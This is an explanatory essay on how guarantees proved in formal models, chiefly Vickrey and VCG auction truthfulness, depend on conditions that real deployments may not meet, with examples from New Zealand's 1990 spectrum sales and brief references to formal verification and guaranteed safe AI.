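# Guarantees proved in a formal model that deployed systems cannot reach

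## What a proved guarantee says about a real system

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder secretly submits one price, the highest bidder gets the item, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If two people bid 10 and 8 for a painting, the first wins and pays 8. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proved that a bidder in this format does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to her. Economists call such rules truthful, or strategy-proof, because no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

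Let v be what the item is worth to a bidder and p the highest bid among her rivals. If she wins, she pays p and gains v − p; if she loses, she gains 0. Her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. She wants to win exactly when v is greater than p, and bidding v achieves this. Suppose the two bids in the example, 10 and 8, are the bidders' true values. The winner would still have paid 8 if she had bid 9, but if she had bid 7 she would have lost the auction and missed a gain of 2. The loser could have won only by bidding above 10, and would then have paid 10 for a painting worth 8 to him. Brown University's lecture notes *Second price auctions* give the result as a theorem that holds for any values the other bidders may have.

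"Whatever the others do" covers only the behaviour of rival bidders. The proof also depends on other conditions, and two of them can easily fail in a real sale.

One assumption is that the bidder's value v is fixed and would not change if she learned what her rivals know. This may well hold for a buyer who wants a painting for her own wall, but it does not hold for a company bidding to drill for oil in unexplored ground, an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics. Each company hires experts to run seismic tests, gets an imperfect estimate of the same unknown quantity, and would probably change its estimate on seeing another's results. The laureate Paul Milgrom explains in *Auction Research Evolving* (2020) that the winner tends to be someone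 who has overestimated the value, and a rational bidder has to allow for that when choosing a bid. A company therefore cannot simply follow the advice to bid what the oil is worth to it, because that worth depends partly on reports it has not seen.

The other condition is that the auctioneer actually charges the second-highest bid. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, describe a bidder who offers $100, wins, and receives a bill for $99. He cannot tell whether anyone else bid $99. They also quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. Bidders who expect this are in effect in an auction where the winner pays her own bid, so they can gain by bidding less than the item is worth to them.

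### From the model to the deployed system

Theorems of the same form exist for other systems. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price idea to many items at once. Engineers prove theorems about programs and neural networks, and a research agenda called guaranteed safe AI aims to prove that an AI system will behave safely. Four terms apply to all of these. A *guarantee* is a property that a theorem proves for every system satisfying stated conditions. A *condition* is an assumption the proof needs; if it doesn't hold for a system, the theorem gives no information about that system. The *model* is the mathematical description the theorem is about. For the painting, it consists of a value v for each bidder and a rule that turns bids into a winner and a price. The *deployed system* is the real auction, program or AI system in use, together with its users, operator and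 surroundings. For the painting, this includes an auctioneer who would like a higher price.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write down the rule that connects the model to the deployed system. Their field is cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as a car or a robot, but nothing in the rule is peculiar to machines. A property proved of a model transfers to the real system only if the assumptions linking the two hold. In symbols:

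(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". On the left, m is the model, x is the material used to build or check it (training data, for instance), and Ĝ is the guarantee proved about them. On the right, w is the real system, e is the environment it operates in, and G is the corresponding claim about them. The letter u stands for all four together, (w, e, m, x), because an assumption A is often a claim about how well the two sides match. One of their examples is the assumption that observations in operation follow the same distribution as the data the designers used to train and calibrate the model, which nobody can check by studying the model alone. In the painting example, Ĝ is Vickrey's result, which no one disputes, so any disagreement about a particular sale is about A.

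Engineers meet this rule most directly in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification. The specification states precisely what the system must or must not do, and people and AI models both get it wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests how well AI models turn programming problems into specifications. In one problem, the specification had to require that paired numbers share no divisor greater than 1. One AI model required only that the numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. A program that outputs such pairs could then pass formal verification. Every step of the transfer would be valid, but G would be the wrong property. A Stanford researcher's post, *Asking the Right Question* (2026), treats knowing what one wants as the part of the work that formal methods leave to people.

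Li and colleagues also counted the assumptions that researchers state for their guarantees. They read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, on control, verification and the checking of systems while they run, and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption with one or more subjects. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels, mostly for how the researchers had abstracted the system and whether the abstraction was faithful to it. Sensing and perception together accounted for 8.5%, and assumptions specific to neural networks for about 4%. The small share for sensing and perception is a concern because safety was the most common kind of guarantee, and a proof that a car will brake in time does little to protect a pedestrian whom the camera missed.

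The figures describe papers and may not describe practice. Li and colleagues warn that their broad label for abstraction may have included some assumptions about sensors or networks, and that some papers may have omitted assumptions because of page limits. Even so, an engineer cannot test an assumption that a paper leaves unstated. Li and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay, who proved safety on the explicit condition that a bounded number of measurements go missing, for example at most k in any m consecutive measurements. An engineer can check that condition by counting the missing measurements.

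### Three questions about a list of conditions

Asking whether a proof's assumptions hold combines three questions that call for different evidence: whether each condition is true of this deployment, whether the conditions are logically consistent with one another, and whether any system that people could actually use for the purpose meets all of them.

Logical consistency is the easiest of these to overlook, because a proof from contradictory premises looks like any other proof. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, writes a conditional proof as A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⊢ P, meaning that P follows from the conditions. If the conditions contradict each other, classical logic allows anyone to derive anything from them, P and its opposite alike. The proof is then valid and gives no assurance about any real system. To rule this out, someone must show that at least one mathematical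 structure M satisfies all the conditions together:

∃M : M ⊨ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ

The conflict can be indirect. In Gopinath's example, the guarantee is that an operator can always revoke an AI agent's authority, but an interface rule lets the agent remove every means of revoking it.

Careful reviewers can miss contradictions among a theorem's assumptions. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) describe translating a standard reference work on mathematical functions into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. For one theorem, about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, an AI reviewer compared an English translation of the Lean version with the original and judged it faithful. But the theorem's assumptions about the completeness of the list of zeros and about their order could not both be true. Mei and Douglas now test for this mechanically by replacing a theorem's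 conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

A property can also hold vacuously without any contradiction. For example, chip designers may prove that every request is eventually acknowledged, using a model in which no request ever occurs. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) quote researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem. O'Reilly's *Formal verification's greatest bloopers*, the summary of a textbook chapter, lists vacuity among the reasons "formally proven" designs have turned out to contain errors, along with implicit or misunderstood assumptions.

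Logicians and solvers can check whether conditions are consistent. Showing that a condition is true in a particular deployment requires evidence about that deployment, which the mathematical structure M can't provide. Gopinath recommends sorting conditions into established, violated and unknown, and counting missing or stale evidence as unknown. Detecting no violations proves little unless the monitoring would have caught one. For example, the Connecticut customer could have kept bidding by post for years without noticing anything wrong.

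When a condition turns out to be false, the proof no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Vickrey's work contains examples of both outcomes. He began by assuming, among other things, that all bidders draw their values from the same distribution. Under his assumptions, the second-price auction and the first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, both give the item to the bidder who values it most, and they raise the same revenue on average. If bidders' values come from different distributions, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, the second-price auction still gives the item to that bidder, but the first-price auction may not, and which auction raises more money depends on the distributions. One has to recheck each argument to find out which conclusions needed the false condition.

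The remaining question is whether any usable system could satisfy the whole list. A condition is *fixably unmet* if it is false in one deployment but someone could make it true without making another condition false. The overcharging auctioneer is an example. Akbarpour and Li observe that the problem disappears if bidders announce their bids publicly and simultaneously, and that truthful bidding is still the best policy. This repair is available, but it has a drawback because many bidders prefer secrecy, and such announcements are uncommon in real auctions.

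A guarantee is *structurally unreachable* if no system usable for the purpose can meet all its conditions at once. The same guarantee can therefore be reachable for one purpose and unreachable for another. The theorem about truthful bidding, for example, assumes that every bidder has a private and settled value. Sales of paintings sometimes come close to this, so the theorem's guarantee is reachable there. It is unreachable in a sale of drilling rights over unexplored ground, because the companies are all estimating the value of the same oil. A government can narrow their disagreement by publishing its own seismic tests, but as long as each company also holds a private report, each could learn something from the others'. An honest auctioneer or better software would not change that.

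The claim that a guarantee is structurally unreachable is far stronger than the claim that one of its conditions is false. A series of failed deployments only weakly supports the stronger claim, since each may have failed in a way that could be fixed. Proving it requires an argument that covers every design people could use.

### Why prove theorems under idealised conditions

Milgrom, who has both designed high-stakes auctions and proved theorems about them, admits he was puzzled that the most celebrated theorems in economics rest on deeply unrealistic assumptions. The theorems he lists assume, for example, zero transaction costs or perfectly rational agents with exactly correct expectations. He argues that a well-chosen simplification clears away "the dust and smoke" and lets people see the forces at work. Auctions also vary too much for any single set of assumptions to fit them all, and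 a model with too many details of one sale can hide what it has in common with others. The second-price theorem supports his argument because it isolates the idea that a bidder's own bid should not set the price she pays, and designers can use that idea in sales where the theorem does not apply.

Some writers on AI safety want theorems to provide more than insight. *Failure might imply existential catastrophe, so we may have a small margin* raises the possibility that only formal or nearly formal arguments can meet all the requirements for the safety of very powerful AI. This argument depends on a theorem's preconditions describing real systems well, which the author grants is "a non trivial assumption".

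Milgrom's defence applies to a theorem's insight, which can still be useful when a condition or two is false, provided that designers stay vigilant and adapt their rules to disturbances in the actual market, as he asks. It does not extend to citing the theorem as assurance that a particular system will behave as proved, because that requires every condition to hold for as long as the system runs.

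### The order of the checks

1. Write out the conditions, including those built silently into the model.
2. Test each one against the deployment. Some will come out unknown, and an unknown condition cannot support the guarantee any more than a false one can.
3. Test them together, for contradiction and then for whether any usable system could satisfy them all. Conditions that look harmless one at a time may exclude each other, and repairing one may break another.
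4. Test the people and the operator. Proofs commonly take it for granted that participants calculate correctly and that whoever runs the system obeys its published rules. This check comes late because people respond to rules, and every repair made at an earlier step changes the rules to which they respond.
5. If the conditions still cannot all hold, decide what to give up: part of the guarantee, part of the purpose, or the proof.

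## Writing out a theorem's conditions: the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction

The second-price auction sells one item, but many sellers have several, and the amount a bidder will pay for one often depends on which others she gets. For example, a phone company may want radio licences for two neighbouring regions far more than it wants either alone. The VCG auction therefore lets bidders make a single bid for a set of items, called a package. It combines Vickrey's work with papers by the economists Edward Clarke (1971) and Theodore Groves (1973). The auction is guaranteed to be truthful and, if everyone reports truthfully, efficient, meaning that it allocates the items to maximize their total value to the bidders.

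The proof of truthfulness takes only five lines, so we can examine what would have to be true of a real sale for each line to hold.

### The rules and the price

1. Each bidder reports a value for every package.
2. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value.
3. Each winner pays the loss her presence causes the other bidders.

To write the price as a formula, let bⱼ(S) be the value that bidder j reports for package S. An allocation x gives each bidder j a package xⱼ and gives no item to two people. Let Oᵢ(x) be the sum of bⱼ(xⱼ) over every bidder j other than i, so that it measures how well the others do under x, going by their own reports. If x* is the allocation chosen under rule 2, bidder i pays

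pᵢ = αᵢ − Oᵢ(x*), where αᵢ = the maximum of Oᵢ(x) over all allocations x.

The term αᵢ is the total value the other bidders could have received if bidder i had not taken part, and Oᵢ(x*) is the total value they actually receive. Bidder i's report does not affect αᵢ.

Suppose there are two items, A and B, and two bidders with these values:

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
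| Bidder 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total value of 6 + 5 = 11. Giving both items to bidder 1 yields 10, giving both to bidder 2 yields 8, and swapping the items yields 7. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would get both items, worth 8 to him, instead of only B, worth 5, so she pays the difference of 3. Without bidder 2, she would get both items, worth 10 to her, instead of only A, worth 6, so he pays 4.

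In this example each bidder values the pair at the sum of its parts, so the prices are the same as in two separate second-price auctions. If bidder 2 instead values the pair at 9, which is more than the sum of its parts, the items go to the same people, but bidder 1 pays 9 − 5 = 4 for A, although nobody bid 4 for it. If bidder 2 values the pair at 12, he wins both items and pays 10. Prices can therefore depend on bids for packages that nobody wins, which is one reason rule 1 requires a value for every package.

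With the values in the table, bidder 2's reports set the prices bidder 1 faces at 3 for A, 5 for B, and 8 for both, and she can't change them. She would gain 3 by buying A, gain 2 by buying both, and lose 1 by buying B. If she reports her true values, the auctioneer, in choosing the highest total, also chooses the purchase that is best for her. The general proof is the same argument in symbols.

### What each line of the proof uses

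Ausubel and Milgrom (2004), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give a proof that runs as follows in the present notation. Let vᵢ be bidder i's true values, and hold everyone else's reports fixed at anything at all. If she misreports, she gets some allocation y and pays some price qᵢ. If she tells the truth, she gets x* and pays pᵢ. Her gain from misreporting is

1. vᵢ(yᵢ) − qᵢ
2. = vᵢ(yᵢ) + Oᵢ(y) − αᵢ
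3. ≤ the maximum over all x of [vᵢ(xᵢ) + Oᵢ(x)], minus αᵢ
4. = vᵢ(x*ᵢ) + Oᵢ(x*) − αᵢ
5. = vᵢ(x*ᵢ) − pᵢ

and the last line is her gain from telling the truth.

Holding the other reports fixed assumes that bidder i does not influence them, so she must not be bidding under a second name or colluding with a rival.

Line 1 contains the most assumptions. It defines the bidder's gain as value minus payment, so a unit of money is worth the same to her however much she spends, and she can spend without limit. The value vᵢ(yᵢ) depends only on the package she receives, so nothing her rivals know could change it. Because the formula has no third term, her bid can have no consequences after the auction closes.

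Line 2 substitutes the published price formula, so it requires the operator to charge that price. Line 3 requires no real-world condition, because no member of a set exceeds the set's maximum. Line 4 requires the auctioneer to have found the true maximum, since an allocation that is merely close to the best is not enough. It also requires the bidder to have known vᵢ and reported all of it. Line 5 again requires the operator to charge the published price. The efficiency half of the guarantee then follows from rule 2, because if all the reports are true, the highest reported total is the highest real total.

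A budget can break the proof even when the bidder can afford the final price. In an example from Ausubel and Milgrom, a bidder values one of two radio licences at $1 billion and the pair at $2 billion, and has $1.2 billion to spend. A second bidder values one licence at $800 million. A third values one at either $1.1 billion or nothing, and the others don't know which. If everyone could report true values, the first bidder would owe $800 million in either case, which she can afford. But she cannot bid more than $1.2 billion for the pair. If the third bidder stays out, she does best by bidding under $400 million for a single licence, so that she wins both. If the third bidder comes in, she needs to bid over $800 million for a single licence, so no report is best in both cases. The condition therefore has to be that no budget limits what a bidder can *report*, which is stronger than requiring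 that everyone can afford the final price.

### The full list

| Condition | Where the proof uses it | Stated or hidden | Who must make it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders know their own values | Line 4 | Hidden: the model hands each bidder a finished vᵢ | Participants |
| Values do not depend on others' information | Line 1 | Hidden: vᵢ depends only on the package | World |
| Money enters linearly | Line 1 | Hidden in the definition of gain | World |
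| No budget binds | Lines 1 and 4 | Hidden in the definition of gain | World |
| Bidders report every package | Line 4 | Stated in rule 1 | Participants, on a form the designer supplies |
| The optimisation is exact | Line 4 | Stated in rule 2 | Designer |
| Each bidder has one identity | Fixing the other reports | Hidden in the numbering of bidders | Participants |
| Bidders do not collude | Fixing the other reports | Hidden: the proof varies one bidder's report at a time | Participants |
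| The operator follows the rules | Lines 2 and 5 | Rules stated, obedience hidden | Designer, who must bind the operator |
| Nothing outside the auction depends on the bids | Line 1 | Hidden in the definition of gain | World |

Ausubel and Milgrom's two-sentence statement of the theorem mentions none of the hidden conditions. It covers "each bidder in the VCG mechanism", which specifies the three rules but nothing about the people bidding. The two economists discuss several of the hidden conditions later in the paper. They call the assumption that bidders value money linearly and have no budget limits a "very restrictive assumption", and suspect that it often fails. The computer scientist Noam Nisan states his assumption about money from the start in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, calling it "an assumption, but a fairly reasonable one in many circumstances".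 They may well be thinking of different sales, since a budget matters far more to a company buying a national set of licences than to someone buying a used bicycle.

A computer-checked proof can leave some of a theorem's conditions out of its listed assumptions. In *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2016) print the second-price theorem as they stated it for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Its listed assumptions are only that values are non-negative, that the auction is a second-price auction and that there is more than one bidder. Private values and linear money are instead built into the definition of a bidder's payoff, which depends only on her own value, whether she wins and what she pays. Kerber and colleagues write that one advantage of computers is that they make no hidden assumptions. This is fair for the steps of the argument, since formalizing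 the proof meant writing out cases that the textbook had skipped as symmetric. But a reader who looked only at the listed assumptions would miss most of the conditions in the table above.

Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib*, reports on translating 20 research papers in economics and computation into Lean with the help of an AI model. The translation revealed minor errors and "unspoken assumptions", but no fatal mistakes. One theorem's strict inequality, for example, needed certain probabilities to stay clear of 0 and 1. Such a gap shows up because the proof fails without the missing assumption. If the definition of payoff leaves out budgets, however, the proof still succeeds, but it describes bidders without budget limits. Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) include a checked treatment of VCG mechanisms in a separate Lean library, also named *EconCSLib*. They leave it to a human researcher to judge whether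 a formal statement captures the intended economic model, and they warn that small changes in assumptions can make a theorem false.

### Who must make each condition true

The last column of the table matters because it indicates where to look for evidence and who could carry out a repair.

A designer can ensure that some of the theorem's conditions hold before bidding starts. *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013) describes using Isabelle to check a specification of the VCG auction and generate a program from it. This gives strong evidence that the program computes what the specification requires. But the Isabelle work covered properties such as non-negative prices and not bidders' incentives, as *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) points out. An operator could also enter a fake bid into a correct program.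 The designer is also responsible for exact optimisation, which may take more computing power than anyone has. If the auction uses a nearly optimal allocation instead, it is generally no longer truthful, a problem that *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) sets out to address.

The participants' conditions are harder to secure because they concern what people do in private. The designer can ban collusion and check identities, but she can't monitor every conversation between bidders or work out their values for them. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, cites research on bidders who must spend effort to estimate their values. In one such model, no reasonable strategy is best whatever the others do, even when only one item is for sale. The theorem assumes that bidders already know their values. The number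 of packages they must value also grows quickly, since n items form 2ⁿ − 1 packages, or 3 for two items and 1,023 for ten.

Auction rules cannot make a bank lend to a bidder or make an oil field's value a matter of personal taste. For such conditions, which depend on the world, the designer's main choice is whether to hold this kind of auction at all.

Some rows fit more than one category. Whether the bids affect anything outside the auction depends partly on the world, since a winning builder who has revealed her true costs may later face subcontractors who bargain harder. But the seller can reduce that pressure by keeping the bids secret. The sorting is a judgement about who has the most control, and it can change from one sale to another.

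### Why the designer cannot simply pick another auction

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that essentially no other auction gives the same guarantee under easier conditions than these ten, provided that bidders might hold any values. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, extended the result to much smaller sets of possible values. Ausubel and Milgrom prove a version in which VCG is the only truthful and efficient auction of reported values where losers neither pay nor receive money.

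The running example shows why. Bidder 2's values stay as they were, while bidder 1's are all multiplied by a number t that rises from 0 to 1, so she values A at 6t, B at 4t and the pair at 10t. The argument assumes only that the auction has the three properties, and does not use the VCG price formula.

Efficiency requires giving her A once 6t + 5 exceeds 8, so she wins nothing until t = ½ and wins A alone from there on. Because the auction is truthful, her honest report is already her best one, and a tiny change in the report by itself gains her nothing. Her gain therefore rises only because the package she wins is becoming more valuable to her, at a rate of 0 up to t = ½ and 6 afterwards. At t = 0 she loses and pays nothing, so her gain starts at 0, and by t = 1 it has reached 6 × ½ = 3. Since A is then worth 6 to her, she must be paying 3. This is the VCG price, derived without the VCG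 formula.

Dropping the requirement about losers allows a slightly larger family, the Groves mechanisms. In these, bidder i pays hᵢ − Oᵢ(x*), where hᵢ can be any amount that depends only on the other bidders' reports. VCG is the Groves mechanism with hᵢ = αᵢ.

For the uniqueness theorem, Holmström also requires the possible values to be smoothly connected. The argument moved bidder 1's values smoothly from zero to their final level, so the auction had to handle every value on the way. Holmström gives an example in which another scheme works when the possible values are not connected like this. Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, later found a weaker condition that is necessary and sufficient under regular assumptions.

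Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm (2025), in *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design with General Type Spaces*, show that a seller can charge more when there is a gap in a bidder's possible values. In their example, the auctioneer knows that one bidder wants either item A or item B, but not both, and values the one she wants at $4 or more. One rival bids $3 for B and another bids $1 for A. The first bidder wants A and wins it, and VCG charges her $1. The auctioneer could instead charge her $4 for whichever item she wins, and the auction would still be truthful and efficient, because she never has a value between $0 and $4. Prasad and colleagues note that bids in fixed steps, which the US communications regulator has tried, also leave gaps. However, small steps let the designer change the price only slightly. In a sale of one item with values in whole dollars, the winner's price can move by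 at most a dollar. To exploit a larger gap, the seller must already know something substantial about the bidders.

Where there are no useful gaps, a designer who rejects VCG has to give up one of its properties:

- **The rule that losers neither pay nor receive money.** This keeps the designer inside the Groves family, free to choose hᵢ. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) study settings in which the participants would like to keep as much of the money as possible among themselves, and there the choice of hᵢ matters a good deal. It doesn't remove any condition from the table, since all Groves mechanisms share the same proof.
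- **Efficiency.** The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the relevant result, Roberts' theorem. If there are at least three possible outcomes, all of which can occur, and preferences are unrestricted, every truthful rule maximises a weighted sum of the participants' values plus a fixed bonus for each outcome. A reserve price works like such a bonus, attached to the outcome in which the seller keeps the item. These rules still maximise something, so the need for an exact optimum doesn't go away. Bidders in an auction usually care only about their own packages, which is a restriction on preferences, and later researchers have extended the theorem to some cases of that kind.
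- **Truthfulness whatever the others do.** A designer can ask for less, namely that each bidder's strategy be best on average, given her beliefs about the others. This brings in less than one might expect. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if bidders' values are independent of one another, and the auction remains efficient and leaves losers alone, each bidder's expected payment is the same as under VCG. A seller who wants more revenue has to look elsewhere.

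Holmström called the uniqueness result "a negative one" for designers. It is useful for showing that a guarantee is structurally unreachable, because it leaves only one design to consider. The result also covers auctions with several rounds. If each bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, the auctioneer could ask for her values and play the strategy for her, so the allocation and prices must match VCG's. A format with several rounds may still spare bidders some of the work of stating a value for every package.

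But Green, Laffont and Holmström worked in the same model as the VCG theorem, with private values and linear money. When values depend on other bidders' information, as with the drilling rights, neither their result nor the truthfulness proof applies. Ausubel and Milgrom note that no efficient auction can then make truthful reporting best whatever the others do. In some of these settings, a weaker property can still hold, in which a bidder does best to report truthfully as long as the others do too.

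## Checking each condition against the market: why the auction is rarely used

New Zealand first sold rights to use radio frequencies in 1990. On the advice of the consulting firm NERA, the government used second-price sealed bids for the first four sales. *Putting Auction Theory to Work* (Milgrom, 2004) prints the results of a sale of seven nationwide television licences. The licences were essentially identical, but the government ran simultaneous second-price auctions, one for each licence.

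| Winner | Licence | Price, set by the second bid (NZ$) | Winner's own bid (NZ$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Network TV | 1 | 401,000 | 2,371,000 |
| Sky Network TV | 2 | 401,000 | 2,273,000 |
| Sky Network TV | 3 | 401,000 | 2,273,000 |
| BCL | 4 | 200,000 | 255,124 |
| Sky Network TV | 5 | 401,000 | 1,121,000 |
| Totalisator Agency Board | 6 | 100,000 | 401,000 |
| United Christian Broadcast | 7 | 401,000 | 685,200 |

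The winners paid NZ$2.3 million in total, about a quarter of what they had bid. The losing bids of 401,000 came from the Totalisator Agency Board, the national betting agency, which bid that amount on six licences and won one. The same bid would have won licence 4, the only one it did not bid on. United Christian Broadcast paid 401,000 for licence 7, though its bid would have won licence 4 for 255,124. The bidders evidently could not guess what the others would do. Milgrom takes the results as a sign that some licences went to the wrong companies, though he grants that nobody can be certain without knowing each company's true values.

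Vickrey's theorem assumes that a bidder has a settled value for the item. Companies in this sale did not, because the value of a licence to a company depended on which others it won. A company that needs one licence and values it at 400,000 may bid that much on a single licence and lose, while an identical one sells for 100,000. If it bids 400,000 on each of two, it may win both and pay for one it cannot use. Another company may need two licences, so that the pair is worth 1 million to it and one alone is worth nothing. If it bids 500,000 on each, it may win only one.

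The government could have met this condition by selling the licences together. Vickrey's 1961 paper covered sales of several identical items. Under his rule, a bidder who wins two items pays the sum of the two highest losing bids made by others. Milgrom suggests copying the Dutch flower auctions, where the first winner takes as many lots as it wants at the winning price and the auctioneer then offers the rest.

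### Low prices and the missing second bid

The second-price rule also let the public see how much more the winners would have paid. Milgrom quotes two cases from McMillan's *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994). In one, a company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. In the other, a company bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The second case is probably a cellular licence listed in *Radio Frequency Tender 2*, a record of prices paid from the government agency Radio Spectrum Management. Write Or Wrong Ltd, which the agency identifies with Telecom, got that licence for $5,000, while BellSouth paid $25.2 million for the neighbouring block, which was almost exactly as wide. After court action, the government put the $5,000 licence out to tender again in 1993.

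Such prices arise when there is only one serious bidder. The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Bids and Regulations* (1990) lists every bid for another block of frequencies that the government offered that year. Telecom bid $500,000, a pair of television companies bid $101,000, and the next bid was $1,122. The lower valid bids included $12, $5 and $0. If the television companies had not bid, a second-price rule would have set the price at $1,122. For a different block in the same tender, the New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990) shows a top bid of $307,700 and a second-highest bid of $45,000.

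The theorem establishes only that a bidder can do no better than bid her value, which leaves open that she could do equally well by not bidding. Rothkopf gives an example. One bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and her rival's anything from 5 to 10. If hers is below 5, she is certain to lose, so she gives up nothing by not bidding, and if preparing a bid costs her anything, she is better off not bidding. When she doesn't bid in those cases, the seller's average revenue falls from 4.58 to 3.33.

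A reserve price, below which the seller keeps the item, would have prevented the NZ$6 sale. The economist Preston McAfee notes that New Zealand set none in *Auction Design for the Real World*. A seller who knows little about the bidders may set the reserve badly, but almost any reserve would have been higher than NZ$6.

Consultants projected revenue of NZ$250 million, but Milgrom puts the actual total at NZ$36 million. Geoffrey Myers, who has written a book on spectrum auctions, puts the shortfall at 85%. The official prices for the three cellular licences add up to NZ$36.4 million, so Milgrom's total may leave out some smaller sales. Including them would barely change the shortfall, but the forecast itself may have been poor. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that New Zealand's cellular prices were very similar to those of comparable licences in later US auctions,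 after adjusting for demographics. The low total is therefore weak evidence against the second-price rule. The prices of individual licences are better evidence that something was wrong with the sale. The government switched to first-price sealed bids, which Milgrom observes did not guarantee higher prices but did hide the winners' profits.

### Conditions that fail for real bidders

New Zealand's auctions did not let bidders bid for packages, so they were not VCG auctions. In 2007, Rothkopf wrote that he knew of no VCG auction in real commerce, except in the simple cases of a single item or identical items. Several of his thirteen reasons why VCG auctions are impractical concern conditions in the VCG theorem that fail for ordinary commercial bidders. A designer can repair some of these conditions more fully than others.

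**Costly valuation.** The theorem takes each bidder's values as given, but a company has to pay engineers and analysts to estimate them. How much it should spend depends on its chances of winning, and so on its rivals, which a truthful auction was meant to let it ignore. A designer can reduce the work by raising prices in rounds. A company then only needs to find out whether a licence is worth more than the current price, and it can ignore packages that have become too expensive. Rothkopf points out that bidders who see each other's bids in such an auction can also use them to communicate. The condition is close to true where estimates are cheap, but no auction format makes it true for a national telephone network.

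**Budgets.** Rothkopf advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. The bidder stopped at $65 million, and the seller could not know that the licence was worth more to him. With a single item, such a bidder's best strategy is still simply to bid everything he can raise. But a rival who values the licence at $70 million will beat him, so the auction is no longer efficient. With several items, truthful bidding may also no longer be the best strategy, as in the example of the company with $1.2 billion to spend. A seller can relax the limit by accepting payment in instalments, though he then bears the risk that the winner goes bankrupt. This only partly solves the problem, and an impossibility theorem limits what any redesign can achieve while budgets are private.

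**Disclosure.** Suppose a government uses a second-price auction to hire a builder, and the lowest bid is $100 million, the builder's true cost. The next-lowest bid is $150 million, which is what the builder will be paid. If the bids are public, the banks, subcontractors and unions that the builder must negotiate with know it stands to gain $50 million. Rothkopf and two colleagues showed in 1990 that if such third parties capture a fraction of the revealed gain, bidders will raise their bids until the government pays, on average, the full amount they capture.

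Keeping bids secret would remove bidders' fear of disclosure, and Ausubel and Milgrom argue that encryption lets people verify the result without seeing the bids. They add that eBay and Amazon customers routinely entrust their maximum bids to the site, so this fear does not always deter bidders. It is harder to dismiss in a public sale. New Zealand's government printed each bidder's name beside its bid, and a government that keeps bids secret has to persuade the losing bidders that it counted the bids honestly.

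Ausubel's ascending auction eases all three of these problems when the items are identical and each additional one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. Suppose there are two identical licences. Bidder 1 would pay 12 for one and 13 for both, and bidder 2 would pay 12 for one and 20 for both. The auctioneer raises a single price from zero and asks how many licences each bidder wants. Once the price passes 1, bidder 1 wants only one licence, so bidder 2 faces no competition for the other and gets it for 1. Once the price passes 8, bidder 2 no longer wants a second licence, so bidder 1 gets the remaining one for 8. These are the VCG prices, and neither bidder has had to reveal, or even work out, that a first licence was worth 12 to her. A bidder with a limited budget can also cut back as the price rises. However, Ausubel and Milgrom acknowledge that some people consider it unfair to charge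 8 and 1 for identical licences when both bidders would have bid the same for one.

**False names.** A bidder can sometimes gain by entering under several names. In Rothkopf's example there are three items, a, b and c. One bidder values the three together at $2, a second values them together at $3, and neither wants fewer than three. If both bid honestly, the second bidder wins and pays $2. If she instead enters under three names, each bidding $1 for a different item, her bids still total $3 and win. Each name pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total value of the other participants' winning bids. Without the first name, that total would be $2, whether everything went to the rival or b and c went to the other two names. With the first name present, the other two names' winning bids also total $2, so the first name pays nothing. The same holds for the other names, so the second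 bidder gets all three items for free.

The seller can fix this if it can establish who is behind each bid, as a government can when it requires licence applications and deposits. But checking a company's registration isn't enough, because two real companies may have a private contract to act as one. Rothkopf concludes that the seller needs complete control over bidders' identities and the contracts between them.

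**Sequences.** Alice needs one ton of sand by Wednesday and values it at $1,000. Bob will hold a second-price auction for a ton on Monday and another on Tuesday. Each auction is truthful by itself, but if Alice expects to pay $600 on Tuesday, she should bid no more than $600 on Monday. Her best bid on Monday depends on how much competition she expects on Tuesday. Bob could fix this by selling both tons in one auction, but if someone else were running Tuesday's sale, neither seller could fix it alone. The theorem assumes that nothing outside the auction matters, which is never quite true for a company that will buy again next year.

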